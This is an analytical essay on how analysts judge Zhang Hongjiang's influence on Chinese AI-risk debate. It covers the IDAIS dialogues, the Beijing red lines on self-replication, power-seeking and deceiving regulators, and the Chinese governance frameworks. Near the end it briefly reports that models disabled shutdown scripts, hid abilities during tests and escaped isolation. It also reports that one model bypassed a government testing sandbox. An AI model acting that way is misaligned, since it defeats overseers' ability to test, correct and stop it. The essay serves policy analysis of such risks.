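# Zhang Hongjiang's influence as a Chinese voice on AI existential risk: how analysts have judged it

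## Who Zhang Hongjiang is and how AI risk entered Chinese discussion, 2018–2023

Zhang Hongjiang (张宏江) is a Chinese computer scientist, technology executive and investor. He was the founding chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a non-profit research institute that opened in 2018 with state support. Since the early 2020s he has publicly warned that advanced AI could escape human control, and in 2024 he signed a statement in Beijing on limits that no AI system should cross.

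Analysts have written a good deal about Chinese scientists and AI risk, but their direct assessments of Zhang are few and short. In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (2024), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, traces how concerns about AI risk spread from Chinese laboratories to the Communist Party leadership, but he does not mention Zhang by name. Findings about Chinese scientists as a group may or may not apply to him.

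### Career and present posts

Zhang studied radio electronics at Zhengzhou University and took his doctorate in Denmark in 1991. He researched ways to analyze and search images and video. He worked in Singapore and at HP Labs in California before joining Microsoft in 1999. There he helped start Microsoft Research Asia, the company's Beijing laboratory, and became chief technology officer of Microsoft's Asia-Pacific research and development group. He left in 2011 to run Kingsoft, a software company listed in Hong Kong, and founded its cloud business.

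According to *Dr. HongJiang Zhang*, a biography from the electric-car maker XPeng, on whose board he sits, Zhang became a venture partner at the investment firm Source Code Capital in December 2016 and chaired BAAI's board from December 2018 to July 2023. He was therefore already an investor when he became the institute's chairman, and he held both positions for more than four years. Source Code's investments include ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

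He kept a tie to BAAI after stepping down. In December 2023, SCAI's *Hongjiang ZHANG* (2023), a speaker profile for a Singapore AI conference, described him as chairman of BAAI's academic advisory committee. In September 2026, *专访张宏江* ("An interview with Zhang Hongjiang"), by Cheng (程, 2026) for the financial news outlet Yicai, introduced him as BAAI's founding chairman and a partner at Source Code. His other posts are mostly corporate. AAC Technologies' *Sustainability Report 2025* lists him as the company's board chairman, and a later version of XPeng's *Dr. HongJiang Zhang* adds a seat on the board of Ant Group, the payments company, from September 2024. NTU's *HongJiang ZHANG*, a Singapore university profile, adds an advisory role at the private equity firm Carlyle and a visiting professorship at Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research.

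None of these biographies mentions a government advisory post. Such profiles usually list them, so the omission is some evidence that Zhang has not held one, although it doesn't rule out informal advice.

### The vocabulary

In this debate, existential risk means the risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its future. Loss of control is a narrower term for an AI system acting in ways its developers and operators can no longer direct or stop. A red line is a capability or behaviour that, by agreement, no AI system should have or show. Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

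Diplomats call official talks between governments Track I, and unofficial talks between scientists, scholars or former officials Track II. The British government's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, to which China sent a vice-minister, was Track I. The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists that began in October 2023, are Track II. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) counts five of these meetings, the latest in London in April 2026.

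The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) is harder to interpret than any of these terms because it means both safety and security. Sheehan points out that it can refer to extreme risks from AI, the cybersecurity of models or the policing of politically sensitive content, and that often only the context shows which is meant. In the statement from the first IDAIS meeting, the English text calls for audits of developers' "information security and model safety", while the Chinese text uses *anquan* for both. In the 2026 interview, Zhang talked about models that do unintended damage and about the survival of humanity, but Yicai Global's English edition used "security" in its headline, *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* (2026). A Chinese document's call for AI *anquan* is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that its drafters share Zhang's worry.

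### How experts reach Chinese policymakers

Technology executives often dominate the American debate over AI policy, but in China, Sheehan writes, senior academics tend to have the stronger voice. They fill government advisory bodies, and officials consult them as policy develops. Business leaders are less eager and less able to shape public debate.

The best-placed scientists hold several positions at once. Gao Wen, a dean at Peking University and the director of a major AI laboratory, sits on several high-level advisory bodies. As of August 2024, he was the only scientist to have led the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, in a "collective study session" on AI. Xue Lan, a scholar of technology policy at Tsinghua, is a counsellor to the State Council, China's cabinet, and chairs the science ministry's seven-member expert committee on AI governance. A larger body, the Strategic Advisory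 Committee on new-generation AI, has 27 members. *Profiles of Members of China's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Strategic Advisory Committee*, a translation from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, drew its biographies of them mainly from the websites of the national academies and the universities, which suggests that the state looks to those institutions for advice.

In May 2023 Robin Li, the chief executive of the search company Baidu, said in a speech that the world must avoid losing control of advanced AI. Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that works on AI safety, wrote in its newsletter *AI Safety in China #1* that it knew of no earlier public reference to the subject by the chief executive of a major Chinese technology company. Li spent most of the speech on the benefits of large models.

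Zhang fits neither group well. BAAI gave him an official setting. According to a report on the news site Huanqiu about its first year, the institute worked under a 2018 Beijing municipal policy for new research institutions, and a vice-mayor spoke at the event the report covered. But Zhang's career has been that of an executive. *Where Does China Stand in the AI Wave?*, by Bit Wise (2024), an anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, includes short profiles of the members of a Beijing panel. It lists state appointments for Xue, while for Zhang it lists BAAI, Microsoft, a company of his own and a venture fund.

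Zhang can still get a hearing from officials. In March 2024 he spoke at the China Development Forum, an annual conference hosted by the State Council's research centre, and a deputy head of that centre chaired his session. The summary in the China Development Research Foundation's record of the forum's seminar on AI development and governance, *人工智能发展与治理专题研讨会* (2024), opens with his hopes that multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, will serve as brains for robots. This access is valuable, but being invited to talk about AI is very different from advising officials on how to restrain it.

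### Zhang's part in the early discussion

Others in China raised AI risk independently of Zhang. An early issue of Ding's translation newsletter, *ChinAI Newsletter 14*, carried a long essay by the philosopher Zhao Tingyang on the risks of superintelligence. Within BAAI, Huang Tiejun wrote more substantially on the subject than Zhang did. Huang directed the institute while Zhang chaired its board. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, a newsletter essay on Huang and two of his peers, reports that Huang discussed a machine "superbrain" as early as 2015.

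In 2021 Huang, Gao Wen and five colleagues published a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what a human mind can do. They considered a system that keeps improving itself until it far surpasses human thought, and warned that the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic" without sufficient countermeasures. The newsletter essay calls the paper meandering and in places confused, with "consciousness" used to mean several different things. Sheehan values the paper because Gao had influence in political as well as technical circles.

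In these years Zhang supported the subject mainly with his reputation and position. In 2021 he and Huang endorsed the Chinese translation of *Human Compatible*, a book on keeping AI under human control by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. By early 2022 Zhang had also publicly discussed the book and AGI safety with Russell at one of China's leading AI conferences. Endorsing a book takes little effort, so the endorsement is notable mainly for its date. OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and Sheehan dates the rapid growth of Chinese discussion to the first half of 2023. Zhang took up the subject before then, when much Chinese safety research dealt more with making models robust and interpretable than with Russell's problem of giving a machine the right goals.

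On 10 June 2023, in the last weeks of Zhang's chairmanship, BAAI's annual conference included a full-day forum on AI safety and alignment, which Concordia AI co-hosted and moderated. Sam Altman of OpenAI called for cooperation with China on reducing AI risks. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, explained why superintelligence might come sooner than he had once thought. Russell and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, discussed cooperating internationally before an arms race could start. Huang spoke about how hard it is to control something more intelligent than its makers. Concordia AI's highlights leave out Zhang, but they cover only a handful of speakers from a long programme, so they are weak evidence of what he did that day.

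Four months later, in October 2023, he attended the first IDAIS meeting, at Ditchley Park near Oxford. He signed the statement that the participants released on the 31st, a day before the British summit opened. The Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023) lists him among the 19 signatories as "Chairman, Beijing Academy of AI", although by XPeng's dates he had left the chair in July. (The "Prof. Zhang" quoted in the same release is Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of Baidu and one of the four conveners.) Sheehan writes that Yao and "three other prominent Chinese computer scientists" signed. Judging by the list, the other three appear to be Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Zhang Hongjiang.

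They signed a statement that AI "may pose an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades". The Chinese version uses the stronger *jiang* (将), "will", instead of the English "may". The signatories asked governments to require the registration of models above a certain level of capability, and to define red lines that, if crossed, would trigger the immediate shutdown of a system and all its copies. They also called on leading developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety.

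Zhang told Cheng in 2026 that a Berkeley professor at the Oxford meeting had asked participants how much of the research money for nuclear power stations goes to safety. Zhang had already compared AI with nuclear power in March 2024, at the Beijing panel that Bit Wise translated. He said he had heard at a closed-door meeting that the share was 95 per cent, and asked whether the AI field shouldn't spend 10 or 15 per cent on safety, since AI too might lead to human extinction. Either figure is less than half the share he had signed up to five months earlier.

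### Reading public statements

Chinese experts discuss AI risk under political limits. According to the newsletter essay on Huang and his peers, prudent people avoid contradicting the Party's guidelines, and a prominent figure may sometimes repeat a message on instruction. But where the leadership has not settled on a position, specialists have considerable room to speak, and what they choose to say is some guide to what they think. The essay's author also suspects that a few scientists take up AI safety to place themselves among the world's farsighted technologists, and considers this more likely the more recent and superficial their engagement is. The author doubts that the warnings are a show for foreigners, since most of them are in Chinese and for Chinese audiences.

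The limits restrict some parts of the subject more than others. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* examined how four Western essays on AI circulated in Chinese. Rivalry between the United States and China is a central theme of all four, yet only 43 per cent of the Chinese sources mentioned it, and one translation replaced "CCP" with "large state entities". Chinese sources, then, can discuss machines escaping control fairly freely, but not the Party misusing them. A Chinese scientist's silence about misuse by the Party is weak evidence of his private opinion.

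Zhang does reasonably well by these standards. He took up the subject before it was fashionable and has returned to it for years, often before Chinese audiences. If anything, his business interests give him reason to play down the risk, since he invests in technology companies and told Cheng that he saw no bubble in AI infrastructure. In the same interview he said that national interests should give way where the survival of humanity is at stake, which is much more than a safe slogan. His remedies are less risky for him to propose. He wants more testing and a cross-border system of coordination and supervision, and China's ambassador to the United Nations had already called for stronger testing and international exchanges in 2023. Zhang probably means what he says, though that doesn't show whether it has had any effect.

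### Three tests of influence

Influence could mean that Zhang spread an idea, brought people together, or changed what the state does. Success at one of these is poor evidence of success at the others.

Showing that Zhang spread an idea would require Chinese writers or officials who cite him, or an argument that can be traced from him to other people. Being early is not enough, because Huang and Gao were also early and wrote at greater length. The nuclear comparison comes closest to meeting this standard. It began with a question in Oxford, and Zhang was repeating it to a Beijing audience within months, but nobody is known to have taken it from him.

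The most useful evidence of Zhang Hongjiang's role in bringing people together is who issued the invitations, whose institution lent its name or money, and whether participants credit him with their attendance. As BAAI's chairman, he shares credit for its 2023 forum with Huang and Concordia AI. Yoshua Bengio, another Turing Award winner, convened the Oxford meeting with Yao, Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, and Zhang Hongjiang attended as a participant. He did have a link to one of the conveners. Tsinghua AIR's *ZHANG Hongjiang joined AIR as Distinguished Visiting Professor* (2021) records his appointment at the institute where Ya-Qin Zhang was dean.

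Influence on what the state does is by far the hardest kind to show. It requires evidence of a rule, institution or commitment that China probably would not have adopted otherwise, and a record linking the scientists to the drafters, such as a committee seat, a consultation or an official who names them. That a policy followed the scientists' warnings proves little, because Chinese leaders have had their own motives. Sheehan notes that signing the declaration at the British summit also kept Beijing from losing its place in international rule-making. Zhang's influence is even harder to show because Gao and Xue were giving similar warnings from inside the advisory system, and anyone who credits him with a policy change has to explain why it did not come from them.

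## The Beijing red lines and the first judgements of Zhang's role, 2024

### The meeting in Beijing

The second IDAIS meeting took place on 10 and 11 March 2024 at the Aman Summer Palace, a hotel in Beijing. The Safe AI Forum, a project of the American research non-profit FAR.AI, hosted it with BAAI. *The State of AI Safety in China* (Zhou, Ng and Tse, 2024), a survey for Concordia AI, lists the same four conveners for Beijing as for Oxford, and Zhang Hongjiang is not among them.

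Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* counted 24 signatories to the resulting statement, including Hinton, Xue Lan and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. Two signatories came from companies. They were Zhang Peng, who runs the model developer Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance. Concordia AI found their signatures notable because neither had voiced major concern about frontier AI before, but added that the signatures did not commit their companies to anything concrete.

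Zhang Hongjiang also signed, and he probably helped to draft the text. Cheng says he did, and Bit Wise says the same of him, Xue and Li Hang together, but neither identifies any passage as his. BAAI's partnership is easier to establish. It gave the foreign organisers a Chinese host with state backing, which may have helped them to attract senior officials, but Huang Tiejun chaired the institute by then. The organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), lists both men as participants, Zhang as founding chairman and Huang as current chairman.

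The scientists settled the statement on the first day and presented it on the second to senior Chinese officials and chief executives, including Kai-Fu Lee of the start-up 01.AI. According to the organisers, the officials "expressed enthusiasm". A press report excerpted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks* went further, treating the officials' presence as a sign of "tacit official endorsement". That reading is generous, because the officials were unnamed and the text was already finished when they heard about it. The philosopher Toby Ord, who attended, told Silicon UK that he had found "remarkable agreement" on safety, but he was describing people the organisers had invited.

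### The five red lines

The signatories open IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) with a warning that unsafe AI may pose "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes". They offer the red lines as a way for countries to coordinate, and expect later meetings to add to the list. The five are:

- Autonomous replication or improvement. A system must not be capable of copying or improving itself unless humans have expressly agreed to it and helped. The ban covers exact copies and also the creation of new systems that are at least about as able.
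- Power-seeking. No system should take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence.
- Help with weapons. No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the conventions on biological and chemical weapons.
- Cyberattacks. No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm.
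- Deception. No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four lines.

The deception line is narrower than its name suggests. A model crosses it if, during a safety test, it reliably hides its ability to build a weapon, but not if it lies to a customer about a refund. The lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception forbid an ability, so testers could find a breach before any harm occurred. The line on power-seeking forbids actions, and it depends on the word "unduly", which the signatories leave undefined. Other lines have the same problem with "substantially" and "serious". This loose wording probably made agreement easier, but a regulator would have to replace it with measurable thresholds.

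The signatories wanted governments to immediately start registering models and training runs above certain thresholds of computing power or capability. Registration would let a government see the most advanced AI within its borders and stop the distribution of dangerous models. National regulators would then adopt common requirements, and an international audit would check whether each country's rules met the global standard. Countries that failed the audit would lose access to global markets for their AI. This penalty is the toughest part of the plan, since it would give a government a commercial reason to regulate even if it did not share the scientists' fears. The signatories also called for multilateral institutions to govern AGI, with powers to enforce the red lines and share the benefits.

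Under the signatories' non-binding proposals, developers would have to show convincingly that a system would not cross the red lines, by means such as rigorous testing, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. Many of the tests did not yet exist, so the signatories urged investment in automated evaluation and in red teaming, where testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. They also repeated the Oxford demand that a third of AI research budgets go to safety, and addressed it to government funders as well as companies.

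### Zhang's own arguments

Zhang soon took the red lines to a more official audience, at a China Development Forum seminar on 24 March where Wu Zhaohui, the vice-minister of science and technology, gave a keynote. Concordia AI reports that Zhang raised the possibility of global catastrophes from AI and said that keeping AI from crossing certain red lines would require closer cooperation between governments and the international scientific community. According to the forum's record, he also spoke of his hopes for robots.

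He explained his thinking more fully at the panel with Xue and Li Hang. The Chinese science platform The Intellectual published the discussion on 26 March, and Bit Wise later translated it. Zhang said he was shocked by Sora, a video-generating model that OpenAI had just shown. Sora had learned from videos, without explicit instruction, that cars keep to the right and what happens when a driver misses a bend. He believed models would keep improving as developers made them larger and gave them more data. He said people who expected this approach to reach its limits soon were "not real practitioners".

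Zhang's sharpest disagreement with Li was over whether Chinese companies could repeat their success at building applications in the internet and mobile internet eras. Li thought they could, because many uses of AI do not need a model as large as GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. Zhang answered that "this time may be really different". He said that earlier AI products each did one thing, but developers were now aiming for generality, and a single new feature in a large model could destroy a company whose only product did the same thing. He argued that a specialised model that scored 70 points would always be at risk from a general model that scored 90, and said that all kinds of translation software had died after ChatGPT came out.

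Li replied that a small model might also score 90 in its own field, at lower cost. Some American companies had found GPT-4 expensive to adapt to their needs. Zhang answered that in that case GPT-4 had not yet reached 90. This reply is weak because it treats every failure of a large model as a reason to wait for a larger one. His point about markets was stronger. When Li observed that other search engines survive alongside Google, Zhang said that Google had 90 per cent of the market and Microsoft had gained only 3 per cent in more than twenty years. Li conceded that the largest models would have broad reach, but did not believe that one model could do everything.

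Bit Wise suggests that discussions like this one can affect whether Chinese developers compete with OpenAI and Anthropic at the frontier or concentrate on applications. Zhang's argument favoured competing at the frontier. He feared advanced AI partly because he expected it to become so capable, but that expectation is also a good reason to build it, so a Chinese investor he persuaded might have funded a larger model.

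He told the panel that every AI model should have to pass a safety certification before release. He supported open-source models, which anyone can download and inspect, because they are easier to verify and review. He may have asked for only 10 or 15 per cent of research spending to go to safety, rather than the third in the Beijing statement, because he thought the lower figure was more realistic for a Chinese audience that included people from industry.

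Financial Times' *Zhang Hongjiang, founder of BAAI* (2024), an interview published on 27 June 2024, quotes him in its headline as saying that "AI systems should never be able to deceive humans". Taken literally, that is far stricter than the Beijing line on deception, which covers only deception about the other red lines. A summary by a financial data company, Eulerpool's *Zhang Hongjiang* (2024), reports that he warned about systems that replicate and improve themselves and called for cooperation, especially between China and the United States. He also praised the British summit and discussed how American export controls on chips might affect Chinese AI in the long run. The summary is imprecise, for instance placing his return to China in the early 2000s, although he joined Microsoft in Beijing in 1999.

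### What analysts said about him

The most detailed judgement came from Concordia AI. In its newsletter, it listed among the key developments of the period that Xue and Zhang had given "their strongest individual statements yet" in support of AI safety measures, though it later wrote more cautiously that these were "probably the strongest public statements either has given". It based its judgement of Zhang on his remarks at the panel and the China Development Forum, including what appeared to be his first public call for a minimum share of research spending on safety. Concordia AI was comparing these remarks with his own earlier ones, not with those of other Chinese experts. It noted that Ya-Qin Zhang already supported such a minimum and that both men were asking for less than they had signed up to.

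In its newsletter, Concordia AI also called Xue and Zhang "highly influential experts", Xue especially in policy circles and Zhang among scientists and the AI industry. This description is useful because it specifies where Zhang had influence. But Concordia AI offers little support for it beyond his past positions at BAAI and Kingsoft, and names no company or laboratory that acted differently because of him.

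Zhou, Ng and Tse found in their May survey that the idea of a minimum level of safety funding had been "essentially absent from Chinese discourse" but was gaining support, particularly within a small set of influential experts. Zhang was one of three people they named, with Kai-Fu Lee and Ya-Qin Zhang, as backing a minimum of between 10 and 20 per cent of staff or funding. He therefore helped to make the proposal more visible in China, but he can hardly have introduced it, since Ya-Qin Zhang had taken it up before him and both had encountered it in the Oxford statement.

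The Financial Times called Zhang "one of China's leading advocates for artificial intelligence safeguards" in the subheading of its interview with him. The description is fair, because he had signed two international statements and argued for safety in front of officials and the public. But it concerns his prominence as an advocate and doesn't show whether he persuaded anyone. Eulerpool repeated the phrase almost word for word in a summary of the same interview, so it does not count as a second opinion.

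In ChinaTalk, Bit Wise introduced the panellists as "all real heavyweights", a description that applied equally to Zhang, Xue and Li. Only Xue received higher praise in the profiles that followed, as "China's ultimate tech-policy guru". According to Zhou, Ng and Tse, Jeffrey Ding recommended the first edition of their survey in his newsletter, ChinAI, but he was praising their research, not assessing Zhang.

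Sheehan discussed Zhang in a September 2024 interview with the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media (Colville 2024, *How China Thinks About AI Safety*). Colville asked him how well the Party's leaders understood AI. Sheehan said that nobody outside really knows, but that one can learn a little from the people the leaders listen to. He first named Yao and Gao, and said that professors at Peking and Tsinghua universities had "definitely been consulted" on AI regulations. He then added the "heads of state-sponsored AI labs", naming Zhang Hongjiang of BAAI and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Lab.

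In context, this suggests that Zhang was among the people from whom leaders might hear about AI. But Sheehan gave no example of leaders consulting him, and the description was out of date, since Zhang had left the chair of BAAI fourteen months earlier. If leaders listened to the heads of state-backed laboratories because of their posts, then by September 2024 they were more likely listening to Huang at BAAI than to Zhang.

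### Yao, Gao and Xue

Three weeks before that interview, Sheehan had published an account of how concern about AI safety spread in China, focusing mainly on Yao, Gao and Xue. He chose Gao because he had briefed the Politburo, and Xue because he chaired the science ministry's expert committee when it issued ethical norms in 2021 that called for AI to remain under human control. He chose Yao because he was perhaps the most respected computer scientist in China and had taught many founders of leading AI start-ups. Sheehan also told Colville that Xi Jinping had sent Yao a personal letter of congratulation. Even in Yao's case, Sheehan called the evidence that his warnings had reached China's top leaders circumstantial.

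Zhang had no comparable credentials. Sheehan does not name him. He lists "the dean of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence" among several senior figures who spoke publicly about safety in the first half of 2023, but that is almost certainly Huang. In discussing the Beijing meeting, Sheehan names Yao and Zhang Peng of Zhipu among the signatories but does not mention BAAI's part in hosting it.

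Sheehan was writing about how ideas travelled from scientists to the Party leadership, so he would probably have mentioned a consultation or draft rule that involved Zhang if he had known of one. That he didn't mention Zhang is some evidence that he knew of none in August 2024. It is weaker evidence that none existed, because private advice in China rarely becomes public. It is weaker still as evidence about Zhang's standing in industry, which was not Sheehan's subject. The September interview shows that Sheehan thought Zhang had some importance.

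Zhou, Ng and Tse made a similar choice. They name Fu Ying and Xue among the key Beijing signatories but refer to BAAI's people as "BAAI leadership". In a separate section on experts who had raised frontier risks in Party venues, they single out Gao and Zhu Songchun, who directs another Beijing AI institute. Gao had published articles in newspapers under the Central Party School and the Party's publicity department, and had written of the possible "extinction of humanity". Zhu had spoken to delegates of the national political advisory body. Both reached the Party more directly than Zhang could through a panel on a science platform.

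*US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) also barely mentions Zhang in its collection of expert statements. Wasil and Durgin searched in Chinese for terms such as "existential risk" and "alignment", and prioritised officials, senior academics, experts at frontier AI companies and people likely to advise policymakers. Zhang appears once, in a footnote that lists him among the "major signatories" of the Beijing statement and wrongly describes him as BAAI's chairman. The paper quotes none of his remarks, although the panel and the forum speech fell within its subject.

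This omission carries less weight than Sheehan's. Wasil and Durgin say they did not aim to be comprehensive and their method was subjective. They used existing English translations where they could, and their quotations from Ya-Qin Zhang, Zeng Yi and two other Chinese experts all come from Chinese Perspectives on AI Safety, a website where Concordia AI publishes its translations. Zhang Hongjiang's absence may therefore reflect what Concordia AI had translated more than what Chinese readers were hearing.

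### The assessors' interest in dialogue

Concordia AI is the main source of direct judgements about Zhang, and it also takes part in the work it describes. It co-hosted BAAI's safety forum in 2023, while Zhang was chairman. In July 2024 it held its own forum at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, with Ya-Qin Zhang among the speakers and guests. Zhou, Ng and Tse list promoting international cooperation as one of Concordia AI's three main areas of work. They disclose that it advises on policy and has taken consulting fees from companies in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore, though they say none of these fees was connected to their report.

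Concordia AI benefits if foreigners believe that influential Chinese experts take extreme risks seriously, because that belief makes dialogue look worthwhile. This is a reason to discount phrases such as "highly influential". Its factual findings are more trustworthy, partly because it reported things that weakened its own case, such as the lack of binding commitments in the Beijing statement and the gap between what Zhang signed and what he proposed. Its involvement also gives it knowledge that an outsider would struggle to get.

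FAR.AI had an even more direct interest in reporting the officials' enthusiasm, because it was describing the success of its own event. Bit Wise's author is anonymous, so their interests can't be checked. Sheehan organised none of these meetings, but he spoke on a panel at the 2024 World AI Conference. He told Colville that its organisers had wanted foreigners there and wanted to show the outside world that China is open and responsible with AI.

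## Whether scientists' warnings reached Chinese state policy, 2021–2026

Between 2021 and 2026, Chinese officials adopted much of the language scientists had been using about losing control of AI. It is harder to show that the scientists caused this, and harder still to show that their unofficial meetings with foreigners made a difference.

### The official texts

In 2021, Xue Lan's committee issued ethical norms that included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, a Carnegie study of CnAISDA, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) write that these norms were the first significant sign of concern about catastrophic risk in Chinese policy. China's binding rules had other aims. The government regulated recommendation algorithms in 2021 and deepfakes in 2022, and its 2023 rules on generative AI required companies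 to carry out assessments that dealt mainly with politically sensitive output.

Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative followed in October 2023, a few weeks before the British summit. It outlined how China wanted to take part in international AI governance, and later safety frameworks were presented as ways of carrying it out.

In July 2024 the Party leadership held its Third Plenum, which sets economic and social policy for the next five years. The plenum's decision included the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The leaders did not specify which risks they meant, but they listed the goal alongside public safety matters such as pandemics. Sheehan told the China Media Project that no earlier policy document at this level had directly mentioned AI safety in the sense of public safety rather than content control. The official explanation of the decision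 mentioned jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official in Jiangsu province went further in the *People's Daily*, calling for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping large general-purpose models controllable.

Two months later, TC260, a standards committee under China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), released the first AI Safety Governance Framework. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes it as the first Chinese text of its kind to include an explicit loss-of-control scenario. The framework says that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control.

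More senior officials then gave such warnings. One of China's seven top officials spoke against unrestrained AI competition at Davos in January 2025, as Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reported. In April the Politburo held its second study session on AI. The official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems for technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response.

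TC260 released Framework 2.0 that September. Sheehan and Singer (2025) describe it in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* as a roadmap for future technical standards. A new appendix listed loss of control first and required humans to keep the final decision. The drafters suggested circuit breakers and one-click controls for "extreme situations". The framework was not binding, but Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn it into binding standards much faster than the United States would. Four months after the first framework, TC260 had drafted a plan of the standards needed to implement it. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, were in force by October 2025.

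Framework 3.0 appeared on 14 September 2026. TC260 wrote it with government research centres, institutes and companies, according to the official notice in 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). The preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) says that AI is already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, in which systems help to improve themselves, and calls for vigilance in case its speed and direction outrun human foresight and control. The preface also cites reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities during tests, or broke out of isolation into real outside systems. One of the framework's five governing principles is to prevent loss of control, but the same chapter makes promoting AI development the "first priority".

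Law professor Wen Yuheng told the state television report *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (央视新闻, 2026) that companies have no legal duty to follow the framework, but that regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising them.

The most dramatic wording appeared in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's theoretical journal, in an article warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs (2026) in the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*. The post adds that some may take the article as the journal's own view, and that the article does not call for a slowdown.

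### Influence or coincidence

The idea of human control cannot have come from IDAIS. The science ministry included it in its 2021 norms, two years before the Oxford meeting, and Fu Ying had led work in 2019 on a set of principles that included keeping AI controllable. Xi used the ministry's formula in July 2026 when he said that AI should "always remain under human control".

The 2021 norms are still evidence that experts influenced policy, because an expert committee wrote them. But those experts worked inside the state's advisory system. Xue signed the Beijing red lines three years after his committee published the norms, so he already held the principle of human control when he joined the dialogue.

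The loss-of-control scenario in the first framework is more promising evidence of Track II influence. The framework came six months after the Beijing meeting, where the scientists presented their red lines to senior officials, and both the framework and the red lines deal with AI that copies itself and seeks power. However, the drafters could have written the same passage without the meeting, because these ideas were available elsewhere. Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen had written about runaway self-improvement in 2021, and Chinese policy analysts read foreign research directly.

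The evidence of influence would be stronger if an official text had soon adopted the Beijing signatories' demands for registration, market penalties or a fixed share of spending on safety. These demands are distinctive enough that coincidence would be hard to believe. Sheehan and Singer mention none of them in their account of Framework 2.0. They also report no testimony from a drafter and no early draft that changed after a meeting.

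The traceable wording in Framework 3.0 comes from official sources. The principle on loss of control ends with almost the same words as the 2021 norms. It also lists technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response, the three systems named in the Politburo's April 2025 summary. The drafters were probably following the leadership's language, as Chinese officials usually do, so the question becomes how the leadership came to use it.

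The scientist Zheng Nanning briefed the Politburo at the April 2025 session, and in July he warned publicly that recursive self-improvement could lead to loss of control, as Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's World AI Conference reports. This is the most direct known link between a scientist worried about loss of control and China's top leaders. His July warning doesn't establish what he told them in April, and a Politburo briefing is an official channel, so we can learn little from it about Track II.

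Beijing also had its own reasons. Singer and colleagues attribute the government's support for CnAISDA mainly to its wish to take part in global discussions. Sheehan and Singer point out that a ruling party that wants control over society also has an interest in controlling AI, and they write of the fear that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control".

By 2026, officials had less need of scientists to warn them that models might escape from tests, because they could read about it happening. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, bypassed a sandbox (a closed testing environment) run by the British AI Security Institute. The same month, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in a headline that its indices of frontier risk had risen severalfold.

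A dialogue might also influence policy without leaving much evidence. In *How China became climate-pilled*, Chan (2026) argues that Chinese policymakers need to see AI safety as a domestic priority rather than a foreign demand, as they came to see climate change. If he is right, an official who picked up an idea at a Track II meeting would have good reason to present it as Chinese. The lack of citations is therefore weaker evidence against Track II influence than it would be in a country where officials gain by naming foreign experts.

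### CnAISDA, the best case for influence

The China AI Safety and Development Association is easier to connect to particular people. Drawing on dozens of interviews, Singer and colleagues describe it as the work of "policy entrepreneurs", people who use their connections and expertise to push an idea into policy. They profile Yao, Xue, Fu Ying and Zeng Yi. Fu became the association's public champion, and Zeng had briefed the UN Security Council on AI and directed a Beijing safety institute.

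Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes at the November 2023 summit, and some Chinese experts wanted a counterpart. Singer and colleagues found no sign that China might create one until BAAI's conference in June 2024, where the American physicist Max Tegmark raised the subject and several Chinese panellists responded with enthusiasm. Rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai then appeared to bid for the role. In September, Zeng showed the United Nations a slide with a name very close to the one the association eventually took. The association's founders launched it in February 2025, at a side event of the Paris AI summit.

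The launch document contains clearer evidence of Track II's influence than anything in the frameworks. It calls for the international community to keep abreast of the most advanced AI systems and be able to curb "the proliferation and operation of dangerous models". The Beijing signatories had given almost the same two reasons for registering models. The launch document also mentions red lines and early-warning thresholds for "catastrophic or existential risks to humans". Yao, Xue and Fu had all signed the Beijing statement, so the resemblance is probably not a coincidence. However, the launch document does not include the demand for registration, so an aim that the scientists had tied to a duty on developers became a general hope for international cooperation.

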